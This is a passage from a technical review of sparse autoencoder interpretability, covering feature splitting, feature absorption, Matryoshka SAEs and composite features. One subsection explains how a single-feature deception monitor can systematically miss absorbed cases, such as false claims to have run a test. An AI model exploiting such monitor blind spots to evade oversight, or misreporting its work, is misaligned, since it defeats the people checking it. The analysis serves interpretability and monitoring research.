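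The number of rays can be small. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 features on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, only four features became active, one for each arm. In one dimension, two features pointing in opposite directions are always enough, which matches the opposed pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense features. But activations from a language model vary in thousands of dimensions, and two tokens in different contexts will almost never lie on exactly the same ray. Splitting then ends close to one feature per input, which makes the dictionary a lookup table rather than a list of concepts.

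A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent feature splitting. A feature that fires at a small strength $z$ along the remaining error of an input lowers the squared error by about $2z$ times the length of that error. In Dorrell's version of the loss, it also adds $2\lambda z$ to the penalty, so a new feature lowers the loss wherever the error is longer than $\lambda$. For any input that activates a feature, the optimal activation leaves an error of exactly $\lambda$ along that feature's direction. If the input does not lie on the feature's ray, it also has error perpendicular to that direction, so its total error is longer than $\lambda$. The penalty makes features unnecessary only for inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$.

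No real SAE is close to this limit. Even the widest SAE of Bricken and colleagues had about 60,000 training vectors per feature. We can infer from the limit which way extra width pushes an L1 dictionary, but not how far it has pushed a particular SAE.

### Concepts without natural parts

Base64 strings contain both letters and digits, so an SAE that separates them uses an existing boundary. Concepts that vary continuously, such as dates, sizes or colours, have no such boundaries. Dorrell's result about rays is not specifically about continuous concepts, but it implies that if a model represents a continuous quantity as a curve that bends around the offset, every point on the curve lies on its own ray, and no finite number of features is enough.

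However, the benefit of extra features shrinks quickly. On the circle from the previous section, the excess penalty falls by about three quarters each time the number of features doubles. An SAE of limited width should therefore split a continuous concept into a moderate number of pieces and use its other features where they reduce the penalty more. It should split frequent concepts into more pieces than rare ones, because the same reduction then applies to more inputs.

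Split features can each look like a real concept. Suppose a model represents years along a curve and an SAE divides it into features that fire on 1890–1905, 1905–1920 and so on. A person reading the examples that most strongly activate the first feature might name it "around the turn of the century" and conclude that the model has such a category. Each feature would be sparse, precise and easy to describe, but the boundary at 1905 would come from the SAE rather than the model. Boundaries that move when the SAE's width changes would be a warning sign. The k-sparse test is less helpful here because it may miss a split into many small parts.

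### The case for a fixed set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting occurs because a smaller dictionary summarises an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return. If so, the exact width matters less than it seems. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops a related idea mathematically and tests it on SAEs of many widths.

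They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions, each with a non-negative strength, from a fixed set of $M$ directions called atoms. The atoms must be far enough apart that different combinations of $K$ atoms always give clearly different vectors. The data must also include every combination of $K$ atoms at a wide variety of strengths.

Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are unique in a strong sense. A dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly, and whose directions are also well separated, cannot use fewer than $K$ active features per input. If it has fewer than $M$ features in total, it needs at least $2K$ active features on some input. If it matches the atoms in both numbers, it must be the original dictionary. Peng and colleagues compare this to a language that saves a word by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with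 "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, its speakers would then need both "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk".

Real SAEs probably have far fewer than $M$ features and never reconstruct perfectly. By a further theorem, such an SAE still recovers the most common atoms if it uses the right $K$ and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Specifically, an SAE of width $m$ recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common. A wider SAE should therefore keep the common atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

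The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, so it covers fewer than six times as many atoms in an SAE 32 times as wide. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore predicts that dictionaries of different widths overlap, but not by how much.

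This theorem excludes pairs in which one atom always accompanies another, so a separate version covers hierarchies. Each family has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, a large SAE has one feature that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. These features fire on the right inputs, though their directions may differ from the atoms.

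This leads to their most surprising prediction, which is that parents lost through splitting should come back in wider SAEs. They explain it with the example of pets, dogs and cats:

- With one feature for the whole family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and the feature fires on all pets.
- With two features, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No feature fires on all pets, so the parent seems to have disappeared.
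- With three features, there is room for "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

### Tests from 512 to 131,072 features

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mostly for search and comparison. The training data came from about 90 million texts. The SAE widths ranged from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step. The number of active features, $k$, was 32 in the four smallest SAEs, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest.

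They first looked for persistent features, meaning those with a match in every larger SAE. A match was a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's, and no two features could share one. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% persisted for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. Two Gemini SAEs of this width that differed only in their random starting point shared 87% of their features, so surprisingly few additional features were lost across the five larger widths.

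Features with similar directions may not fire on the same inputs. When Peng and colleagues matched features by the correlation of their activations instead, persistence fell to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Both figures are still higher than one would expect if wider dictionaries replaced broad features with narrower ones throughout. More frequent features were more likely to persist, especially in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts. Many features also had matches in SAEs trained on different texts.

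For comparison, they ran k-means, a clustering method that assigns each text to exactly one group. As the number of groups grew, the groups all became smaller. The SAEs instead kept a similar number of broad features and added narrow ones. The comparison is useful because Dorrell's wide limit, with one active feature per input, is also a kind of clustering. The SAEs showed no sign of approaching that limit, but the setup didn't require it, since each text could have up to 128 active features.

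To test hierarchies, the researchers used labelled words, cities and species. For each label, such as "starts with a", "is in Europe" or "is a mammal", they picked the single feature and threshold with the best F1 on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of all three hierarchies, including the broadest. The city texts had to include a direct question about which country or continent the city was in, because without it no SAE detected the continent reliably.

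The letter "a" in the Gemini SAEs shows a parent disappearing and returning. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "starts with a" feature fired:

| Width | Active features ($k$) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

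At 2,048 features, the SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general feature missed most words with those beginnings. At 131,072, all four two-letter beginnings had their own features, and the general feature fired on nearly everything again. The general feature's direction had changed little at 2,048 features, so matching by direction alone would have counted it as persistent.

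But the return coincided with an increase in $k$ from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features, which fits the Gemma Scope result that splitting is more common at low L0. The change in $k$ also makes the prediction about width harder to assess, since the parent may have returned because the SAE had more features in total, allowed more of them to be active at once, or both.

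A larger $k$ can also reduce the share of persistent directions. With 128 active features, this share fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Under the theory, $k$ has to be right, not just large, but the true $K$ of a real model is unknown.

### What separates the two accounts

The accounts agree that in small dictionaries a parent feature absorbs some of its children's directions, but they disagree about large ones. Under Dorrell's conditions, if a child never occurs without its parent, no optimal dictionary of any width has features for both. Peng and colleagues expect both features once the dictionary is wide enough. Their refinement also ends with the atoms, while Dorrell's continues until each ray has its own feature.

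Much of the conflict comes from how the two objectives limit activity. Replacing two active features with one that fires less strongly than their sum always lowers the L1 penalty. The theorems of Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active features to $K$, so an input that is already within the limit gains nothing from using fewer. For example, four features pointing right, up, left and down reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at once. If $K = 2$, a fifth feature is useless. But for a circle of radius 1, the average L1 penalty with four features is 1.27, and using more features to divide the circle more finely brings this down towards 1. In line with this, Peng and colleagues argue that curves need not be a separate kind of representation, and report that small sets of their features trace the curves for dates and colour codes.

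The accounts also differ in their assumptions about the data. Peng and colleagues assume that atoms exist, while Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. In the hierarchical theorem, a parent's strength varies freely and can be much lower than its child's. Moving any fixed share of the parent's direction into the child would then require a negative parent activation on some inputs, which the SAE cannot produce. If the parent always has the same strength, as may be roughly true of a yes-or-no property like a first letter, the SAE can make this move without any error. It can then use a single feature for parent and child together, which takes up one fewer place in the budget of active features. The theorems also exclude dictionaries with nearly parallel directions, which Dorrell's wide limit produces.

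The experimental results conflict less than the theories do. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest Gemini SAE, including chains such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", while Dorrell found no strict hierarchy among the GPT-2 features. But the Gemini pairs met a looser standard, which only required the parent to be active on at least about 70% of the inputs that activated the child. Pairs with that many exceptions can easily satisfy Dorrell's condition. The two studies also used different types of SAE, TopK and L1.

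So far, the evidence for a fixed set of features comes from embedding models. The base64, "L" and GPT-2 results all come from activations at single tokens inside a language model, which is where most SAE research is done. A vector that summarises a whole text may be easier or harder to decompose, and the returning parents have so far appeared only in vectors of that kind. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

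## Feature absorption: a general feature that skips some of its cases

Chanin and colleagues used their spelling exercise for Gemma-2-2B to examine how general features behave at single tokens inside a language model, which the embedding-model results don't show. They found features that seemed to represent a first letter but did not fire on certain words starting with it. On those words, a narrower feature supplied the first-letter direction instead. They called this feature absorption. Unlike the uppercase and lowercase features for L, such a general feature has exceptions that its strongest activations don't reveal.

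### The word "short"

Feature 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 (about 16,000 features, L0 of 59) looks like a "starts with S" feature and detects such words with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt containing several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". The linear probe for S classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation vector contains the letter information.

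Feature 1085 fires on "short" and other variants of this one word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as feature 6510 would have if it had fired.

To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ablated the features one at a time on "short". They measured the model's output score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by well under 0.5.

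Feature 1085 could also have mattered because the model identifies the word "short" and retrieves its spelling from that. To test this, Chanin and colleagues repeated the ablation but removed the probe direction from what they subtracted, so the feature's S component stayed in the activation vector. The large effect disappeared, even though the part they subtracted makes up more than 99% of the feature's length (its cosine with the probe is 0.12). Almost the entire effect on spelling must therefore come from the small S component of a feature that anyone would label "the word short".

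### Why absorption lowers the loss

Dorrell's analysis showed that moving a little of a parent's direction into its child's feature lowers the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues continue this move until absorption is complete. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child, here "starts with S" and "short". Both concepts have strength 1 whenever they occur. The child never occurs without the parent, so an input contains both with probability $p_{11}$, only the parent with probability $p_{10}$, and otherwise neither.

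The SAE has one feature for each concept and no biases. The absorption parameter $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the parent's direction the child's feature has taken over:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, both features match their concepts. At $\delta = 1$, absorption is complete. There are three kinds of input to check:

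- If only the parent is present, the input is $f_1$. The parent feature fires at $(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot f_1 = 1$ and the child feature at $f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $f_1$.
- If both are present, the input is $f_1 + f_2$. The parent feature fires at $(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$ and the child feature at 1. The reconstruction is $(1 - \delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$.
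- If neither is present, both features are off and the reconstruction is zero.

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, which leaves the sparsity penalty to decide between them. The two activations sum to $2 - \delta$ on inputs with both concepts and to 1 on inputs with only the parent. Leaving out the constant $\lambda$, the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

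The proof has a gap because it doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. The child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which reaches 1.41 at full absorption. SAEs normally fix this length at 1, so some of the saving might come from the extra length rather than from absorption.

The correction is not in the paper, but the arithmetic is short. Dividing the child's decoder direction by $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ means multiplying its activation by the same number. The cost on inputs with both concepts becomes

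$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

Its slope is $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which is negative for every $\delta$, so more absorption still lowers the penalty. With the same probabilities, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.271. The longer decoder direction therefore accounted for about two fifths of the original reduction, and the conclusion holds without it.

### An experiment with four directions

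The derivation compares only dictionaries of this one form and does not show that training will find the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does by training an L1 SAE with four features on data containing four concepts, each with its own true direction in 50 dimensions and all perpendicular to one another. One concept occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered every direction.

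They then made one of the rare concepts (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), keeping everything else the same, including the child's overall rate of 5% of inputs. These are the probabilities used in the calculation above. The child's decoder direction became a sum of the two true directions. The parent's feature kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The features for the two independent concepts did not change.

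This is strong evidence that the hierarchy causes the absorption, since the SAE had the right width, the true directions did not overlap, and the SAE had solved the independent version perfectly. But the problem is very easy, and Plascencia's runs with 256 overlapping directions contained no combined features of this kind, so the toy result alone would be weak evidence about language models. It matters mainly because it reproduces what happened with "short".

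Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 perpendicular directions, allowing an average of two active features per input. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while each of the other ten concepts occurred on 15% of inputs. The SAE again absorbed the parent's direction into the child's feature. This may be because an average input contains 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the SAE can represent with two active features. Full absorption removes the need for one feature on each input with the child, which lowers the average number of features needed to 1.90. The experiment does not show whether a BatchTopK SAE with a higher limit would do the same.

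### Partial absorption

Real concepts probably do not always occur at the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly around 1, the parent feature no longer switched off completely on every joint input. They call this partial absorption. The table gives some of their examples:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent feature | Child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
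| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers closely fit the unit-length version of the derivation. With $\delta = 0.78$, the parent feature should fire at $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$ and the child feature at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$. The child feature adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent feature supplies the rest. If the parent's strength is below 0.78, the child feature adds too much, and the parent feature cannot correct this because its activation cannot be negative. A $\delta$ of 1 would cause such errors on about half of the joint inputs, which explains why training did not reach full absorption.

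Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences. When both were present, the parent feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 and the child feature at 1.05, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.32. When the child occurred alone, its feature fired at 0.95 and added some of the parent's direction where there should have been none. Such exceptions limit absorption because it causes reconstruction errors in these cases, but a 5% exception rate did not eliminate it. This matters for language models, where most pairs of related concepts probably have exceptions.

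### Precision and recall on the first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues next looked for a first-letter feature for each of the 26 letters in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They chose the feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with that letter's linear probe. Usually one feature, or at most a few, stood out, and choosing by a k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results. The chosen features varied widely in how well they detected their letters, and no SAE matched the linear probes.

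L0 had a large effect on the SAEs' first-letter features, which tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. But the best L0 also depended on the letter, so these averages are a poor guide for choosing an SAE. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0.

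Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off between precision and recall in their synthetic benchmark. The true directions are known there, so imperfect probes or odd spellings cannot fully explain the trade-off.

Absorption would produce low recall at low L0, because a tight limit on the number of active features makes it more valuable to leave the parent feature off. But low recall can also occur without absorption. If L has split into an uppercase and a lowercase feature, the lowercase one will miss every capital L. A feature may also be a weak detector. Absorption does not explain why precision falls at high L0.

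### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an absorption rate that first sets aside ordinary splits. For each letter, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the letter's main features with the k-sparse test for splitting.
2. Collect the words on which none of these features fires but which the linear probe classifies correctly. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
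3. Estimate the effect of ablating each feature on these words. For speed, they use integrated gradients, which approximate an ablation by adding up gradients between a baseline and the actual activation.
4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S words and 40 of them meet the conditions for absorption, the rate is 4%.

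Chanin and colleagues set these thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work equally well. The cosine threshold is very lenient, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. This threshold is meant to discard obviously irrelevant features with little computation before the ablation. The ablation requirement provides most of the evidence for absorption.

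The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. It showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including L1 SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. The increase with width conflicts with Peng and colleagues' claim that parent features return in wide dictionaries, although their widest SAEs also allowed more active features.

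The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By around layer 18, attention has copied the letter information from the word to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a feature at the word then has little effect, whether or not the feature has absorbed anything.

The metric probably undercounts absorption in earlier layers. It misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction, because none of them has a clear lead over the others. It also excludes partial absorption, because it doesn't count a word if the main feature fires on it even weakly.

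Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the metric to address these problems in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. They measure how much each feature contributes to the activation vector along the probe direction, instead of ablating features. This works at every layer and can count partial absorption and several absorbing features at once. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives two conditions for full absorption in a test of this type: the main features must be essentially off, and the feature with the largest contribution must supply at least 40% of the projection onto the probe direction. However, a contribution along the probe direction does not show that the model uses it, and showing this was the main strength of the original ablation evidence.

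Karvonen and colleagues applied the adapted metric to SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and also found more absorption in wider SAEs and less at higher L0. The original L1 design did worse than all six alternatives they tested. This fits the derivation, in which even a small amount of absorption lowers the L1 penalty. The patterns differed substantially in the smaller model Pythia-160M, possibly because it represents spelling less robustly.

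The word "absorption" also has another meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary in which one parent feature replaces the features of its children. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active and each active feature costs $\lambda$, coding them separately costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

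$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

When only one child is active, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. A token like "short" is a single word, so it has only one active child, and this threshold cannot explain the first-letter results, where the child's feature replaces the parent's. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their notion from the one Chanin and colleagues measured.

### Matryoshka SAEs

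Absorption lowers the loss because the child's feature can supply the parent's direction whenever the parent's feature is off. Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, make this substitution costly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the features and choose several cut-off points $m$. The first $m$ features must reconstruct the input without help from the rest, and the loss adds up the errors for all cut-offs:

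$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Each feature has one activation per input, and every reconstruction that includes the feature uses that same activation. The SAE therefore cannot turn a parent feature on for the small dictionary and off for the large one.

In the two-concept example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's feature but not the child's. On an input with both concepts, it reconstructs $(1 - \delta) f_1$ instead of $f_1 + f_2$, which gives a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption would raise this error from 1 to 2 but reduce the L1 penalty by only about $0.59\lambda$. For very small $\delta$, however, the extra error $\delta^2$ is smaller than the reduction in the penalty, which is close to $\lambda\delta$. With an L1 penalty, we should therefore expect nested training to reduce absorption sharply but not eliminate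 it.

Bussmann and colleagues first compared an ordinary L1 SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on a small artificial hierarchy of 20 features. Parent features fired alongside their children in the Matryoshka SAE but not in the L1 SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also closely matched the true directions.

A small language model trained on children's stories provided a more natural example. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the general feature no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features and the same average sparsity had separate features for both names and a general feature that still fired on them.

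For the main test, they trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features as well as the full width. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | about 3 | about 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

For most interpretability work, a tenfold reduction is worth losing two percentage points of explained variance. Training also took about 50% longer. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions got worse by about as much as with other SAEs, at least at higher L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased only slightly with width in Matryoshka SAEs, and that the design's general advantage over other SAEs was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200.

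Nesting may not fully solve the problem. It prevents absorption only if a cut-off separates the parent feature from its child. If both belong to the same block of features, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, and training favours absorption as much as before. Choosing the cut-offs at random during training would sometimes separate any given pair, but Bussmann and colleagues obtained slightly better scores on Gemma with fixed ones. The small inner dictionaries can also blend concepts, because they have too few features to represent each separately.

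The evidence for this improvement is also narrow, because the Gemma figures come entirely from first letters. We know little about how well they carry over to hierarchies such as "insult" and "sarcastic insult", where the parent is harder to label. It is also unclear how much the absorption score varies between repeated runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the SAEBench metrics but left this one out because it diagnoses a single failure rather than overall quality. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.49 and 0.05, but it could easily reorder designs with similar scores.

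Other designs also reduce absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that its hierarchical SAEs perform about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and that both do much better than TopK. Matching pursuit SAEs did significantly worse than TopK, which is consistent with how poorly they matched the true directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. *C²R* (2026) argues that Matryoshka training makes reconstruction worse and lacks a clear theory of why it should work. It instead penalises redundant patterns of feature activation directly. The calculation above gives at least part of such a theory, but only for two concepts and only when the cut-off is in the right place.

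### What a single-feature monitor misses

Suppose a developer finds a feature that seems to represent deception and sets an alarm to go off whenever it fires. The strongest activations all look right, and precision on a test set is high. Absorption would still make the alarm miss particular kinds of deception, most likely those common and distinctive enough to have their own features.

Such gaps are worse than the same number of random misses. If a monitor with 95% recall missed messages independently, ten deceptive messages would all escape it about once in ten trillion attempts. But if the missing 5% is one absorbed case, such as false claims to have run a test, the monitor would miss ten such claims every time. Measured recall also depends on how often this case appears in the test set, and a test set without it would not reveal the gap.

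Lowering the alarm threshold can help with partial absorption but not with full absorption, where the feature's activation is exactly zero. In the four-direction experiment, the parent feature fired at 0.22 on some joint inputs, which a threshold of 0.5 would have missed and a threshold of 0.1 would have caught. In a real SAE, a lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

The developer could also monitor the absorbing features, but would first have to find them. With labelled examples, the method used for "short" works, though a linear probe trained on the same examples would probably be a better monitor, as it was for first letters. Without labels, Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for an asymmetry between encoder and decoder. In the two-concept example, the decoder directions of parent and child overlap more as $\delta$ grows, but the parent's encoder direction stays perpendicular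 to the child's decoder direction, because $(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1) = 0$. A pair with this pattern would be worth checking, although encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons.

Interventions on a single feature are unreliable for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B gave for a word by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and a randomly chosen letter's feature to its usual strength. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, with the narrower SAEs and an L0 between 75 and 150. Even there, the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change for some words to none for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting feature 6510 to zero does nothing to a word on which it was already off, but the researchers did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

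## Composite features: several concepts stored as one

An SAE can store unrelated concepts, such as a colour and a shape, in one composite feature if they occur together often enough. Unlike absorption, this does not require a hierarchy between the concepts.

### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes, each along its own direction, and every input shows one shape in one colour. A dictionary with one feature per colour and one per shape has 20 features, two of which are active on each input. A dictionary with one feature per combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", has 100 features, only one of which is active on each input. Both reconstruct every input exactly, but the second is sparser, even if colour and shape are independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates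 the problem with three colours and three shapes, where nine composite features replace six separate ones.

Storing combinations uses up dictionary width quickly. With ten sizes as a third property, the separate dictionary grows to 30 features and the composite one to 1,000. A real SAE can therefore store only some combinations, and it gains most from the common ones. For example, adding a red-circle feature to the 20 separate features reduces the number of active features by one whenever the input is a red circle. That happens on 1% of inputs if all combinations are equally common, but on 30% if red circles make up that share of the data.

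The extra feature could also represent a concept that the dictionary still lacks. Suppose every concept has strength 1 and the L1 penalty has $\lambda = 0.2$. A missing concept adds 1 to the loss on each input where it occurs, and giving it a feature reduces this to 0.19. Storing a combination of two known concepts reduces the loss on its inputs only from 0.38 to 0.27. Adding a new concept therefore reduces the loss about seven and a half times as much as adding an equally common combination. We should expect an SAE to cover the common concepts first and to add combinations once the remaining concepts are much rarer than the most common pairs, which makes composite features mainly a problem of wide dictionaries.

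The fully composite dictionary has no feature for "blue" alone. The best single detector of blue might be "blue square", which fires only on blue inputs but misses nine tenths of them, for an F1 of 0.18. Ablating this feature also removes "square", and steering with it also adds "square". If the SAE has no feature for blue triangles, it can combine "blue square" with "red triangle", but this captures only half of the blue-triangle vector's squared length and adds red and square components that the original vector lacks.

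A dictionary with 60 features might keep the 20 separate ones and add the 40 most common combinations. Its "blue" feature would then fire only on blue shapes that have no feature of their own, much like a parent feature after absorption. In the fully composite dictionary, the k-sparse test of Chanin and colleagues would correctly show that "blue" has split into ten features. But a researcher who tests only colours would miss that "square" has also split into ten, and that "blue square" belongs to both groups.

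The concern is older than the SAEs discussed here. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argued that the L1 penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual concepts. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on artificial data with two hidden dimensions. A reader objected that the true features of their first dataset were not the ones they had intended, so the SAE had not composed anything. Anders and colleagues conceded the point. Calling a feature composite requires an independent way to identify its parts. This was hard even with two hidden dimensions and data they had made themselves, and nobody knows the true directions for a language model.

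### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing dictionaries with one another. They asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique set of features that is complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature consists of smaller ones). They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 and 33,000 features.

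The first method, stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new feature duplicates it.

Testing every possible combination of features would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and features above it tended to raise it. For Gemma Scope, the threshold was 0.4. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data.

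In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was clearly incomplete. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. Differences between training runs explain few of the missing counterparts, because 94% of features had a counterpart when the two SAEs were equally wide.

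A feature that repeats information already in the other SAE has to replace its counterparts there instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked features across the two SAEs wherever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Some groups were ordinary splits. In others, a single feature of the larger SAE was close to several features of the smaller one, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". Cosine similarity alone cannot show whether such a feature is composed of its neighbours or only lies between them.

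### Decomposing "Einstein"

To look for parts more directly, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and no text. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-features, about four of which are active for each original feature.

Many of the decompositions are easy to read:

| Original feature | Meta-features |
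|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of the variance of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise that figure somewhat, even for random vectors, but hardly to anywhere near 55%. The decoder directions therefore share a good deal of structure, although 45% of their variance remains unexplained.

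Leask and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions make sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five original features these related to most. It chose correctly 73% of the time, while guessing would score 20%. But the four wrong options were random features, so the model rarely had to tell similar features apart. For example, "German", "scientist" and "famous" are enough to pick a feature for Einstein over one for rugby, but they would fit a feature for Max Planck equally well.

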